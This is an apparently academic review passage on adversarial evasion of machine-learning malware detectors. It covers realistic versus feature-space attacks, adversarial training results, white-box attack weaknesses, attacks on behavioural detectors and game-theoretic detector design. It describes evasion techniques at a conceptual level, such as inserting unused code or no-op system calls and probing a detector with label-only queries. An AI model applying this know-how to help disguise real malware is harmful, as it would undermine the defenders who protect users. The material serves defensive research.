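Real changes also have side effects. When an attacker modifies a working program to change its feature vector x by δ, other features usually change too. Pierazzi and colleagues write this side effect as η, so the altered file has the vector x + δ + η. In the three-feature example, δ switches on x<sub>2</sub>, which alone would lower the score from 0.6 to 0.4, but η also switches on x<sub>3</sub>, which raises the score to 0.7. With real software, the attacker usually cannot calculate η in advance, and the same addition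 can have different side effects in two different programs.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a working file can evade the detector only if some vector that satisfies the feature-space constraints evades it. They also prove that such a vector guarantees a working evasive file if the attacker can produce every allowed change of features exactly, as with an image whose pixels can each take any value. Software rarely meets this condition. An evaluator can still use the feature space to rule out attacks, but only if the search is exhaustive and the constraints allow every change possible in a real file.

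### Checking that the file still works

No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so Υ can only be a list of tests. An attack's success rate therefore depends on how strict those tests are. Pierazzi and colleagues attacked Android malware detectors by adding code from benign apps to malicious ones. They designed the added code never to run, so that the malicious behaviour would stay the same. They then installed and started each altered app on an emulator. This test could reveal serious damage but could not exercise every function.

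The data set contained about 170,000 apps. The targets were DREBIN, a linear classifier that records which components an app contains, and Sec-SVM, a hardened version that spreads its weights over more features. The attacker knew everything about both. DREBIN detected 5,330 of the 5,952 malicious test apps and Sec-SVM detected 4,108. The attack produced an evasive version of every detected app except those on which the code-analysis tool crashed.

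Tong and colleagues used a sandbox to look for malicious behaviour in altered PDFs. When they ran 500 attack files that other researchers had published, only 376 did anything the sandbox recognised as malicious. The other 124 may have been broken or needed conditions the sandbox lacked. An evaluation without this check would have counted all 500 as malware.

A sandbox check also affects which files enter a test. Tong and colleagues drew the starting files for their main attack from 500 malicious PDFs, which were selected from a pool of 10,980 because the sandbox detected them reliably. Results for these files may not hold for malware that hides its behaviour from a sandbox.

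How plausible a file must look and what preprocessing it must survive depend more on the defender. If nobody inspects files by hand, a program can look odd without hurting the attack. Preprocessing can defeat an attack without any change to the classifier. For example, Rosenberg and colleagues' attack inserts system calls that have no effect, and Pierazzi and colleagues object that a defender could recognise these calls and filter them out before classification.

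### Do unrealistic changes help the defender?

In adversarial training, the defender retrains a detector on altered malware labelled as malware. Dyrmishi and colleagues needed 45.3 seconds on average to produce an altered Windows program with a realistic attack, and 0.002 seconds to alter a feature vector with a standard gradient method. Producing 1,500 examples would therefore take about 19 hours with the realistic attack and three seconds with the gradient method. If training on the altered feature vectors protected a detector against real altered files, defenders could skip the realistic attack.

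Tong and colleagues tested this on PDF detectors. Their main attack, EvadeML, inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a PDF, guided by the detector's score and a sandbox. They retrained each detector repeatedly, either on files from EvadeML or on altered feature vectors, then attacked it again with EvadeML. The table shows the share of 100 malicious test PDFs for which the attack failed. SL2013 and Hidost use a document's structure, while PDFRate uses its content and metadata.

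| Detector | Original | Retrained on vectors | Retrained on vectors with conserved features fixed | Retrained on EvadeML files |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 87% | 96% |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 100% | 98% |
| PDFRate, numerical features | 2% | 100% | Not applicable | 96% |
| PDFRate, yes-or-no features | 100% | 100% | 100% | Not needed |

A feature is conserved if changing it alone would break the file's malicious function. In the three-feature example, the network connection is conserved. In a PDF, it might be the entry that holds a script to run when the document opens. Tong and colleagues found eight conserved features among the 6,087 used by SL2013 and seven among the 961 used by Hidost. They then generated new training vectors that kept each conserved feature i at its value in the original malware's vector x<sub>M</sub>, so that x<sub>i</sub> = x<sub>M,i</sub>.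 This rule removes only some of the impossible vectors. In the three-feature example, it would leave three altered vectors, of which two are impossible.

When Tong and colleagues used an ordinary statistical method to pick eight features for SL2013, only three of them were conserved. Malware often differs from benign files in ways that are easy to change, such as a missing author name, and a feature that is essential to an attack can also be common in benign files. Expert judgement gave mixed results. Fixing only the features related to JavaScript raised SL2013 to 100%, but Hidost to just 53%.

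A classifier that used only the conserved features of SL2013 resisted EvadeML completely, but it raised too many false alarms to be practical. A similar classifier for PDFRate missed every file in an attack that exploited a flaw in the feature-extraction software. The full PDFRate detector, once retrained against a simulated attacker that could not change the conserved features, still caught 98% of those files. Conserved features were therefore more useful as a limit on the simulated attacker than as a detector's only inputs.

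The detectors hardened with EvadeML, which were retrained on real files, did well against EvadeML, but most of them stopped none of the examples from another attack, MalGAN. The detectors retrained on feature vectors, with the conserved features held fixed, stopped all of MalGAN's examples. Those examples were also feature vectors, not files, although Tong and colleagues argue that an attacker could build the corresponding files because MalGAN only adds features. Most of the detectors hardened with EvadeML also failed against the 376 published attack files.

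Dyrmishi and colleagues repeated the comparison in three domains, each with a realistic attack and an unrealistic one that takes less computation. In text classification, the realistic attack replaces words with synonyms, while the unrealistic one misspells them. For traffic from botnets (networks of infected computers), only the realistic attack keeps related measurements consistent. For Windows malware, the realistic attack, AIMED, alters programs and checks them in a sandbox, while the unrealistic one alters feature vectors freely. The table shows the share of realistically altered examples that each model still classified correctly.

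| Domain and data | No hardening | Hardened with cheap examples | Hardened with realistic examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text, film reviews | 5.49% | 9.34% | 17.72% |
| Text, offensive tweets | 11.56% | 19.2% | 43.21% |
| Text, news | 16.07% | 17.29% | 26.14% |
| Botnet traffic, Neris | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic, Rbot | 84.85% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic, Virut | 70.84% | 100% | 100% |
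| Windows malware | 76.25% | 76.83% | 95.24% |

Hardening models with examples that take little compute to generate gave partial protection for text, full protection for botnet traffic and almost none for Windows malware. Generating four times as many examples did not help with text or malware. Making the malware vectors obey a set of written rules about Windows files did not help either. All the vectors from one method satisfied those rules, but the detector retrained on them scored 75.75%, slightly worse than with no hardening.

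Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute the differences to where the examples lie in the feature space. They compared the directions in which the two kinds of attack move an example, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The average was between 0.88 and 0.97 for botnet traffic and about 0.9 for the two text data sets they measured, but only 0.39 for malware. Among the malware attacks, AIMED moved a file about 42 times the distance to the nearest benign example, while those that need little computation moved it at most about 2% of that distance. Retraining on such small changes did little to prepare the detector for the large ones.

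The full protection for botnet traffic is limited evidence because nobody built altered traffic for the test. The realistic attack also changed feature vectors, under rules meant to ensure that matching traffic could exist. In the malware test, the researchers computed the gradient-based examples on a neural network but used them to retrain a random forest, a model made of many decision trees. Switching models may have made those examples less useful. The 95.24% comes from testing against the same attack that supplied the training files, and the PDF results give reason to doubt that it would hold against another attack.

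Tong and colleagues got large gains from altered vectors where Dyrmishi and colleagues got almost none, but the two tests differ in more than the file type. Tong and colleagues attacked and retrained the same detector over many rounds, while Dyrmishi and colleagues added one batch of examples to the malware detector's training data. Neither result settles whether defenders in general need realistic examples. Both support testing the hardened detector on real files, including files from attacks not used in its training.

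Later work continues to argue for realism. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) proposes hardening detectors with altered programs instead of altered vectors, on the grounds that only a realistic assessment of the threat leads to effective defences. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) starts from a list of transformations and calls a detector robust if none of them can change its verdict from malicious to benign. It proves that any such detector is equivalent to a monotonic detector on some set of underlying features, meaning one whose score never falls as those features increase.

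The detector in the three-feature example is not monotonic, because switching on x<sub>2</sub> lowers the score. If a detector is monotonic and records only what a file contains, an attacker who can only add things to the file cannot lower its score. This guarantee covers only the listed transformations, and it can reduce accuracy. Pierazzi and colleagues cite a monotonic detector for Windows malware that had many false positives and detected 13% less malware on average.

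### When full knowledge does worse

A white-box attacker has all the information a black-box attacker has, so could always do at least as well, but the attack an evaluator runs may not use that information effectively. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, tested attacks on Android detectors with 10,000 features, each a 0 or 1 recording whether an app contains a particular item. Gradient methods from image recognition produce fractions, which the attacker then has to round.

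Suppose ten features are all 0, and setting any one of them to 1 lowers the score by 0.1. An attacker who needs to lower the score by 0.3 could set three of them to 1. But a method that minimises straight-line distance would instead raise all ten to 0.3, because that is a distance of √(10 × 0.3²) ≈ 0.95 rather than √3 ≈ 1.73. Rounding to the nearest whole number then sets all ten back to 0, so the attack changes nothing.

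This is why the Carlini–Wagner attack, a white-box method that minimises straight-line distance, did badly. Mimicry, which makes malware resemble benign examples and needs only the target's outputs, evaded all three hardened defences more often. The table gives the share of malicious examples that evaded each defence when the attacker could change any number of features.

| Attack | AT-rFGSM | AT-MaxMA | PAD-SMA |
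| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carlini–Wagner, best earlier rounding | 26.10% | 37.18% | 8.25% |
| Carlini–Wagner, improved rounding | 68.36% | 65.37% | 36.82% |
| Mimicry | 83.92% | 83.09% | 67.20% |
| σ-binary | 99.45% | 96.62% | 94.56% |

The improved rounding changes features one at a time, starting with those the attack had moved furthest, and stops when the example passes. The σ-binary attack, which Jafari and Shameli-Sendi designed for yes-or-no features, also uses full knowledge of the detector and was the strongest against every hardened defence. Knowing the parameters therefore helped once the search suited the features. PAD-SMA had looked much safer in an earlier evaluation, where it classified more than 83.45% of examples correctly under each of 15 gradient-based attacks.

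A white-box test finds the worst case only if its search is good enough. An evaluator can guard against a weak search by running several attacks, including black-box ones, and counting a file as evadable if any of them succeeds. The rates in the table are for feature vectors. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi did not build the altered apps, so some of these evasions may not correspond to any working program.

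### Programs that behave differently each time

A behavioural detector adds another difficulty because its features depend on what happens during a particular run. The same malware can make different system calls from one run to the next, for example when a server does not answer. A program altered to look benign in one recorded run may therefore look malicious in the next. If an altered program has a 90% chance of passing each run, independently of the others, it has only a 59% chance of passing five in a row.

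In *Tarallo*, Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues (2024) designed an attack around this problem. Their attacker runs the malware several times and records the calls, then either works from the longest record or looks for additions that suit several records at once. The attack only adds calls, because removing or changing existing calls could break the program. It counts as a success if the altered program runs again in a sandbox and the detector classifies the new record as benign. They report that Rosenberg and colleagues had measured only whether an altered list of calls fooled the classifier, which is an easier test.

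The attack succeeded with up to 99% of programs against two neural-network detectors and needed 27 additional calls on average. The modified malware kept its original behaviour in 89% of cases. If both percentages refer to the same programs, between 88% and 89% evaded the detector and still worked as before at the highest success rate. Digregorio and colleagues call their analysis preliminary, and both targets were research models. Their results nevertheless show that a behavioural detector can be easy to evade even when the attacker can only add to the behaviour it records.

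### Why counting changed bytes says little about cost

In image recognition, researchers limit how much an attacker may change a picture because a person would notice a large change. Few people look at the bytes of a program, so a large change can have almost no downside for the attacker. Tong and colleagues point out that an attacker can insert many no-op instructions without affecting the malicious function, while removing a single script tag may destroy it. A malware writer cares less about the size of a change than about the work of building a reliable tool, the queries and sandbox tests, and the risk of breaking the program or attracting attention.

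In the Android attack by Pierazzi and colleagues, evading Sec-SVM required changing more features than evading DREBIN, so an evaluation based on feature counts would rate Sec-SVM as more robust. But the attack tool made the changes automatically, usually in under 100 seconds per app, and the altered apps were similar in size and other overall statistics for both detectors. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that measuring the attacker's effort by distance in the feature space overestimates the protection.

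The same caution applies to a cap on how many bytes the attacker can change. The label-only attack in *MiniMal* altered a third or more of each file on average. A cap of 10% would probably have made its targets look much safer, but a real attacker would have no reason to stay under it.

Counting an attacker's changes is more meaningful when something in the setting limits them. For example, a mail server may reject large attachments, and some ways of altering files break more programs as the changes accumulate. A provable guarantee also needs a unit, and *RS-Del* states its guarantee in edits to the file. Researchers can also use counts to compare defences if they test each one with the same files, attack and permitted changes. They should report results for a range of limits, because the ranking of the defences can depend on the limit.

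Jafari and Shameli-Sendi found such a reversal when they counted changed features. With at most ten changes, 23.32% of examples from their strongest attack evaded AT-MaxMA and 36.34% evaded PAD-SMA. With at most 50, the rates were 65.17% and 89.79%. With no limit, PAD-SMA did slightly better, with 94.56% of examples evading it and 96.62% evading AT-MaxMA. AT-MaxMA also flagged 9.61% of benign apps and PAD-SMA 10.43%, compared with 3.13% for the undefended network, so some of the defences' resistance to small changes may come from flagging more files of every kind.

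## Who moves first and what each side gains

When every change carries a penalty for the attacker, the attacker's best choice of files to alter and the defender's best choice of detector depend on each other. Game-theoretic models handle this circularity differently, depending on who moves first and whether the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses.

### A threshold under attack

In this example, a detector gives each file a single score and flags every file above a threshold τ. Benign scores are spread evenly from 0 to 0.5 and malicious scores from 0.4 to 1. For thresholds up to 0.5, the false positive rate is 1 − 2τ. For thresholds from 0.4 up, the detector misses a share (τ − 0.4)/0.6 of unaltered malware. The defender's loss is twice the miss rate plus the false positive rate.

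A defender who ignores the attacker sets the threshold at 0.4, which gives a false positive rate of 20% and a loss of 0.2. Raising the threshold to that point reduces false positives without missing more malware. Each further increase of 0.01 cuts the loss from false positives by 0.02 but adds 0.033 to the loss from missed malware.

Now suppose the attacker gains 1 for evading detection and loses 5 for each unit by which it lowers a file's score. A file with score s has to drop by s − τ, so altering it earns the attacker 1 − 5(s − τ), which is positive only if the file scores within 0.2 of the threshold. With τ at 0.4, the attacker would gain a net 0.5 by disguising a file that scores 0.5, but lose a net 0.5 by disguising one that scores 0.7. The detector now misses all malware that originally scored up to τ + 0.2, which is a share (τ − 0.2)/0.6 of all malware for thresholds between 0.2 and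 0.8. At a threshold of 0.4, it misses a third of all malware, and its loss rises from 0.2 to 0.867.

A defender who anticipates this response commits to a threshold of 0.2. At that level, the effort of disguising even the lowest-scoring malware cancels the gain from evasion, so nothing gets through. Any higher threshold would add more loss from missed malware than it would remove from false positives. The defender's loss is 0.6, all from false positives.

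| Threshold | False positive rate | Misses, no attack | Loss, no attack | Misses under attack | Loss under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0% | 0.6 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 20% | 0% | 0.2 | 33.3% | 0.867 |
| 0.495 | 1% | 15.8% | 0.327 | 49.2% | 0.993 |

No company would accept a detector that blocks 60% of its legitimate files. It is optimal in the model only because the loss function gives a false positive half the weight of a miss. If both had a weight of 2, the best threshold under attack would rise to 0.5, which produces no false positives but lets half of all malware through. The best threshold changes once the weight on false positives passes 5/3, so a small disagreement about weights can reverse the recommendation. This is one reason to set a limit on false positives instead.

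With a limit of 1%, the lowest permitted threshold is 0.495. Above that, the loss increases with the threshold whether or not anyone attacks, so the defender chooses 0.495 in both cases. Taking the attacker into account raises the miss rate that the defender should expect, from 15.8% to 49.2%.

The defender can still make evasion harder. If the attacker's penalty for lowering a score is 10 per unit instead of 5, the attacker lowers a file's score by at most 0.1, and the miss rate at the same threshold falls to 32.5%. *A survey of game theoretic approach for adversarial machine learning* (Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi, 2019) treats this as the advantage of moving first. The defender can give more weight to features that the attacker cannot change without damaging what the malware does.

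### When both sides choose at once

If the attacker must alter files without seeing the threshold and the defender must set the threshold without seeing the altered files, no fixed threshold is stable in this example.

For any threshold τ above 0.2 but below 1, some malware scores within 0.2 above it, so the attacker's best response is to lower those files' scores to exactly τ. The defender can then catch all of them by lowering the threshold very slightly. At τ = 0.4, a third of all malware would score exactly 0.4. A threshold of 0.39 would catch all of it and raise the false positive rate only from 20% to 22%, cutting the loss from 0.867 to 0.22.

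At a threshold of 0.2 or below, evasion brings the attacker no net gain, so the attacker leaves the files unmodified. The defender then does better by raising the threshold back to 0.4. At a threshold of 1, all malware passes without modification, so the defender does better by lowering it. Because one side can always gain by changing its choice, there is no Nash equilibrium with a fixed threshold. In any equilibrium, the defender would have to choose the threshold at random.

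Committing to 0.2 is still the best fixed choice for a defender whose threshold the attacker will see. The outcome isn't a Nash equilibrium, because the defender would do better by raising the threshold once the attacker has given up. The commitment works only if the defender cannot raise the threshold later, or if the attacker would notice and respond.

### Zero-sum min-max

For a detector with many features, let w be its parameters, X the feature vectors of the files, and X′ the same vectors after any alterations. C<sub>D</sub>(w, X′) is the defender's cost and C<sub>A</sub>(w, X′) the attacker's, and each side wants its own cost to be low. The zero-sum model sets C<sub>A</sub> = −C<sub>D</sub> and has the defender solve

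min<sub>w</sub> max<sub>X′ in 𝒰</sub> C<sub>D</sub>(w, X′),

where 𝒰 is the set of alterations the attacker could make. The defender needs to know this set and its own costs, but nothing about what the attacker wants. In the models that Zhou and colleagues review, 𝒰 usually has a simple form. In one, the attacker may delete up to a fixed number of features, and in another each feature may take any value within an interval.

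The order of moves does not matter in a zero-sum game that has a saddle point, which is the zero-sum version of a Nash equilibrium. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives a condition under which the Stackelberg equilibria of a zero-sum game are exactly its saddle points.

The threshold example has a saddle point if changes take the attacker no effort but cannot lower a score by more than 0.2. The defender sets the threshold at 0.2, and the attacker lowers every malicious score by 0.2, to between 0.2 and 0.8. Almost all of this malware is still above the threshold, but the attacker cannot do better. Given the lower scores, 0.2 is also the defender's best threshold. This equilibrium requires the attacker to keep lowering scores even though doing so gains nothing. If changes take any effort, the attacker stops making them, the defender raises the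 threshold, and the equilibrium no longer holds.

Ignoring the attacker's costs is a more serious error here than ignoring false alarms. The attacker cannot alter benign files, so for any given detector, the attacker maximises the defender's loss by maximising misses. But the attacker's costs determine which files are worth altering.

Without costs or a cap, the attacker could give every malware file a score of 0. Any threshold at or above 0 would then miss all malware, and the defender's best option would be to flag every file, for a loss of 1. Under a 1% limit on false positives, the model would predict a miss rate of 100%, compared with 49.2% for the attacker with costs.

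There is some evidence that this pessimism makes detectors worse. Zhou and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which they trained classifiers against two kinds of attacker. One could move an instance anywhere within the valid range of its features, and the other was penalised for changes that would reduce the instance's malicious value. Training against the unrestricted attacker lowered accuracy when the actual attacks were mild, while training against the restrained one worked well at every level of attack they tried.

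The zero-sum model is useful because it bounds the defender's loss. For any detector w, no alteration X′ in 𝒰 can cause a loss greater than the maximum over 𝒰, whatever the attacker's reasons. In the threshold example, a defender who doesn't know the attacker's costs might plan for changes of up to 0.3. The best threshold is then 0.1, and the loss is at most 0.8. This bound holds against the attacker who moves files by at most 0.2, but the defender's loss is 0.2 higher than necessary and the detector flags 80% of benign files.

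This bound is reliable only if 𝒰 includes every change the attacker would make. If the defender plans for changes of up to 0.1, the min-max threshold is 0.3 and the bound on the loss is 0.4. The attacker who can profitably move files by 0.2 then gets a sixth of all malware through and raises the loss to 0.733. The min-max value is therefore most useful as an upper limit on the harm that an attacker restricted to the changes in 𝒰 can do to an existing detector. It is a poor basis for choosing between detectors if some of those changes would cost the attacker far more than they could earn.

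### The Stackelberg prediction game

Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, give the attacker costs and let the defender move first. Their running example is a spam filter. The second player represents all senders of email, honest and dishonest, although for malware it is simpler to think of it as the attacker. The two costs are

C<sub>D</sub>(w, X′) = Σ d<sub>i</sub> ℓ<sub>D</sub>(w·x<sub>i</sub>′, y<sub>i</sub>) + (ρ<sub>D</sub>/2)‖w‖²,

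C<sub>A</sub>(w, X′) = Σ a<sub>i</sub> ℓ<sub>A</sub>(w·x<sub>i</sub>′, y<sub>i</sub>) + (ρ<sub>A</sub>/2n) Σ ‖x<sub>i</sub>′ − x<sub>i</sub>‖².

Here x<sub>i</sub> is the original feature vector of file i, x<sub>i</sub>′ the altered one, y<sub>i</sub> its true class and n the number of files. The score is the weighted sum w·x<sub>i</sub>′, and a positive score means "malicious". The losses ℓ<sub>D</sub> and ℓ<sub>A</sub> measure how bad a score is for the defender and the attacker, and the weights d<sub>i</sub> and a<sub>i</sub> let some files count more than others. The last term in the defender's objective penalizes extreme parameters, while the last term in the attacker's penalizes changes to files, with a larger ρ<sub>A</sub> increasing that penalty.

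The defender chooses w first. The attacker sees w and chooses an X′ that minimises C<sub>A</sub>(w, X′). The defender anticipates this and solves

min<sub>w</sub> max<sub>X′ in R(w)</sub> C<sub>D</sub>(w, X′),

where R(w) contains the attacker's best responses to w. The maximum is there only to deal with ties. If several responses are equally good for the attacker, the defender prepares for the most harmful one. In the zero-sum model, by contrast, the maximum runs over everything the attacker could do, however unprofitable.

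The attacker must know the detector's parameters, and the defender must know the attacker's losses and costs and which changes the attacker can make. The defender also assumes that the attacker will act on those costs. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning: Perspectives from Adversarial Risk Analysis*, call such assumptions doubtful in security, where opponents try to hide this information.

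One optimisation problem inside another is hard to solve. Brückner and Scheffer point out that the general problem is NP-hard even if every cost and constraint is linear, so no known method solves all cases efficiently. They therefore add two conditions: the attacker's loss must be smooth and convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate low points), and every feature vector must correspond to some real object. The attacker's best response then takes the form

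x<sub>i</sub>′ = x<sub>i</sub> + m<sub>i</sub>w.

Each file moves in a straight line in the direction in which the score changes fastest, and a single number m<sub>i</sub> is the distance it moves. The defender can solve for w and all the m<sub>i</sub> together. The combined problem is still not convex in general, so standard software may stop at a solution that is only locally optimal.

In the simplest case, the attacker's loss is the score itself. With equal weights a<sub>i</sub> = 1/n, the attack lowers every score by κ = ‖w‖²/ρ<sub>A</sub>. If ‖w‖² is 4 and ρ<sub>A</sub> is 8, κ is 0.5. An ordinary support vector machine, a classifier trained to keep both classes at a distance from its boundary, has target scores of at least 1 for malicious files and at most −1 for benign ones. To keep those distances after the attack, the targets for the unaltered files must be at least 1.5 and at most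 −0.5. Brückner and Scheffer show that this version of the game is equivalent to an existing method, the support vector machine with uneven margins. As ρ<sub>A</sub> grows, κ approaches zero and the game approaches the ordinary support vector machine.

This attacker also lowers the scores of benign files, which is unrealistic. A second version uses the loss log(1 + e<sup>s</sup>) for a score s, so lowering an already low score gains the attacker almost nothing. With ρ<sub>A</sub> at 16, the simulated senders added an average of 9.9 words to each spam message and deleted 11.6, but they added only 0.3 words to each legitimate message and deleted 0.3.

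The condition that every feature vector must match a real object is the weakest point for malware. In the previous section's three-feature example, a working malicious file could have only two of the eight vectors. If the defender's model lets files move anywhere along w, the defender may give up accuracy to prepare for attacks that nobody can carry out.

Brückner and Scheffer compared seven kinds of filter on four email collections. They trained each filter on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from the oldest 4,000, and repeated this 20 times. They tested the filters on later mail, divided into 20 successive portions per collection, which gives 80 comparisons between any two methods. The table counts the comparisons in which the Stackelberg filter with the log(1 + e<sup>s</sup>) attacker scored significantly better or worse. The score combines the share of spam caught with the share of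 flagged mail that was spam.

| Compared with | Significantly better | Significantly worse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Support vector machine | 69 | 6 |
| Logistic regression | 57 | 5 |
| Support vector machine for invariances, a worst-case method | 30 | 18 |
| Stackelberg filter with a worst-case attacker | 48 | 9 |
| Stackelberg filter with the linear attacker | 23 | 10 |
| Nash logistic regression | 16 | 14 |

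Modelling an attacker with costs helped more than assuming a worst-case attacker. The advantage nearly disappeared on one collection that covered less than three months, where Brückner and Scheffer think the mail hardly changed between training and testing. All the mail dated from before the experiment, so no spammer was responding to these filters. The test therefore shows that the game-based filters coped better with several years of changing spam, but not how they would fare against someone who had studied them.

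### The Nash prediction game

The Nash prediction game uses the same two costs but has both sides choose at once. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, look for a pair (w\*, X\*) such that

C<sub>D</sub>(w\*, X\*) = min<sub>w</sub> C<sub>D</sub>(w, X\*) and C<sub>A</sub>(w\*, X\*) = min<sub>X′</sub> C<sub>A</sub>(w\*, X′).

Each side knows both cost functions and all the available choices, but not what the other has chosen. Both must act rationally, and there must be only one equilibrium. If there are two and each side follows a different one, their combined choices can be arbitrarily bad for both.

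An equilibrium exists if the losses are convex and smooth, if the penalties on w and on changes to files curve upwards strongly enough, and if each side's set of choices is closed, bounded and convex. A convex set contains every point between any two of its members. The threshold example fails these conditions because its loss jumps when a file crosses the threshold. A yes-or-no feature, such as whether a program contains a particular library, fails them too because it has no intermediate values. Brückner and colleagues say that a defender can allow intermediate values anyway. The resulting detector is usually more defensive than necessary, but less so than one built for the worst case.

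Proving that the equilibrium is unique requires further conditions. Brückner and Scheffer published such conditions in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (2009), but Kanzow found a flaw in the proof, and the three then replaced the theorem. The new theorem requires the two losses to have the same curvature at every score and the product ρ<sub>D</sub>ρ<sub>A</sub> to exceed a bound that depends on the losses and weights.

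The bound simplifies when all files have equal weight, the penalties are the squared ones given earlier, the attacker's loss is log(1 + e<sup>s</sup>) and the defender's loss is log(1 + e<sup>−ys</sup>), with y = 1 for malicious files and −1 for benign ones. The two curvatures are then equal, and ρ<sub>D</sub>ρ<sub>A</sub> ≥ 1 guarantees a single equilibrium. If the attacker is penalised only lightly for changes, with ρ<sub>A</sub> = 0.1, the condition requires a ρ<sub>D</sub> of at least 10, and a penalty that large keeps the detector's weights small. A game that fails the condition may still have a single equilibrium.

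Brückner and colleagues give two ways to compute the equilibrium. One adds up how much each player could gain by changing only its own choice, and searches for the pair of choices at which that total is zero. The other repeatedly adjusts each player's choice in the direction that improves that player's outcome.

Brückner and Scheffer warn that the Nash strategy may be a poor choice for a defender if the attacker isn't rational in the assumed way, if there are several equilibria, or if the attacker learns about the detector before acting. An attacker who can probe the detector can learn about it this way. The Stackelberg solution requires neither a unique equilibrium nor an uninformed attacker, so it is the safer choice for a commercial product. On their email data, the two approaches performed almost equally, with 16 significant wins to 14.

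### Models in which the attacker leads

Zhou and colleagues describe two models that reverse the Stackelberg order, so that the attacker commits first and the defender responds. In the one by Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton (2011), the defender uses the equilibrium to decide which features to measure, preferring those that are hard to change. Each side knows the other's payoffs, and the method finds the equilibrium using simulated annealing (a randomised search) and integer programming. Liu and Chawla (2010) write the game as a max-min problem that requires knowing only the attacker's payoffs.

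Brückner and Scheffer object that having the attacker announce the coming attack contradicts the idea of an adversarial problem, because it leaves the defender with only an ordinary training task. The objection is fair for a detector in use today, which has to classify a new file before anyone has labelled it. It is weaker for the detector's next update, because the files a vendor has already collected no longer change, and the vendor can retrain on them before other customers receive copies. Malware can still rewrite itself or download updates as it spreads, so the attacker-first model fits best when later copies resemble the collected files.

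The attacker in such a model has to plan for the defender's response. In the threshold example, gathering files at 0.4 would be pointless because the defender would lower the threshold to just below 0.4. An attacker who controlled all malware could instead spread the altered files between about 0.31 and 0.5, thinly enough that a lower threshold would add as much in false positives as it saved in misses. The defender would then have no reason to move down from 0.5. The best such plan gets 18.75% of malware through and gives the defender a loss of 0.375, well below the loss of 0.6 from committing first. A defender who updates quickly can therefore gain a lot by moving second. The calculation assumes that attackers coordinate perfectly, whereas separate malware writers would each want their own files to be among those that get through.

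### Matching the model to the deployment

| Model | Deployment it fits | What the players must know | When a solution exists | How hard it is to compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-sum min-max | A detector that needs a guarantee against a list of changes | The defender knows the possible changes and its own costs | The defender's cost is continuous, and both sets of choices are closed and bounded | Practical if the worst change for a given detector is easy to find |
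| Stackelberg, defender first | A product that attackers can buy and test | The attacker knows the detector, and the defender knows the attacker's costs and possible changes | Both costs are continuous, both sets of choices are closed and bounded, and the attacker has one best response to each detector | NP-hard in general, fast for linear least-squares models |
| Nash | A remote filter that attackers cannot probe before they act | Both know all costs and possible choices, but not the other's choice | The costs are smooth and convex, and both sets of choices are closed, bounded and convex | Practical with iterative methods if the equilibrium is unique |
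| Stackelberg, attacker first | A detector that the vendor retrains on malware already in circulation | The defender sees the altered files, and the attacker knows how the defender will respond | As for the defender-first game, with the roles reversed | The defender's part is ordinary training, but the attacker's plan can be hard to find |

The existence conditions in the table are sufficient, not necessary. The defender-first threshold game has a solution even though its losses jump.

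The defender-first model assumes that attackers have white-box access to the detector. Few attackers do, and Brückner and colleagues call the model a pessimistic approximation. Rios Insua and colleagues link white-box access to sequential moves, because an attacker who moves second has time to study the detector. They consider black-box access the most reasonable assumption when both sides move at once.

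That pairing is misleading for evasion attacks with many queries. An attacker who submits versions of a file until one passes is responding to the detector, even if they learn none of its parameters. In the threshold example, an attacker who can adjust a file's score and sees only labels can find the threshold by binary search, and then does nearly as well as one who already knew it. A label-only attacker with plenty of queries belongs in the defender-first model, while the Nash model suits an attacker who has to send the file without testing it first.

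No single-round model exactly fits a vendor that keeps updating its detector. Brückner and colleagues suggest treating this case as a repeated simultaneous game when the defender can add each attack to its training data. But the detector stays fixed between updates and attackers can test against it, so the defender-first model describes that interval better. Which model is closer depends on how long the interval lasts compared with the time an attack takes.

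### What solvers can handle now

Since 2020, researchers have found fast and exact solutions to one special case of the defender-first game. Both sides use squared losses, and the detector's score is a weighted sum of the features. The attacker has a desired score z<sub>i</sub> for each file and chooses x<sub>i</sub>′ to minimise

(w·x<sub>i</sub>′ − z<sub>i</sub>)² + γ‖x<sub>i</sub>′ − x<sub>i</sub>‖²,

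where γ is the cost of changes. The best response has an exact formula, and the score after the attack is

w·x<sub>i</sub>′ = (w·x<sub>i</sub> + αz<sub>i</sub>)/(1 + α), with α = ‖w‖²/γ.

The new score is a weighted average of the original score and the one the attacker wants. If a file scores 0.9 and the attacker wants 0, the score falls to 0.45 when ‖w‖² and γ are both 1, but only to 0.72 when γ is 4. Larger weights in the detector give the attacker more influence over the score, so the defender has to balance limiting that influence against accuracy on unaltered files.

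Substituting this formula into the defender's problem removes the inner optimisation. According to *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), the first exact method, by Bishop and colleagues (2020), then had to solve a series of large matrix problems, about 30 for each of the 2021 paper's test cases. Wang and colleagues showed that one such problem is enough, and reduced it to a simpler form. The largest speedup they report over the earlier method is more than 20,000-fold.

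Later work turned the game into an ordinary least-squares problem whose solution must lie on the surface of a sphere. *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (Wei, Xu and colleagues, 2026) solves this version by repeating a few simple steps, after doing the most demanding matrix calculation once. The table gives times in seconds on a laptop with 128 GB of memory. In the sparse data, one entry in 10,000 is nonzero.

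| Artificial data | Wang and colleagues' method | Earlier iterative method | Wei and colleagues' method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 features, 20,000 examples, dense | 31.1 | 16.1 | 16.5 |
| 30,000 features, 15,000 examples, sparse | 342.5 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 30,000 features, 90,000 examples, sparse | 489.8 | 2.8 | 9.0 |

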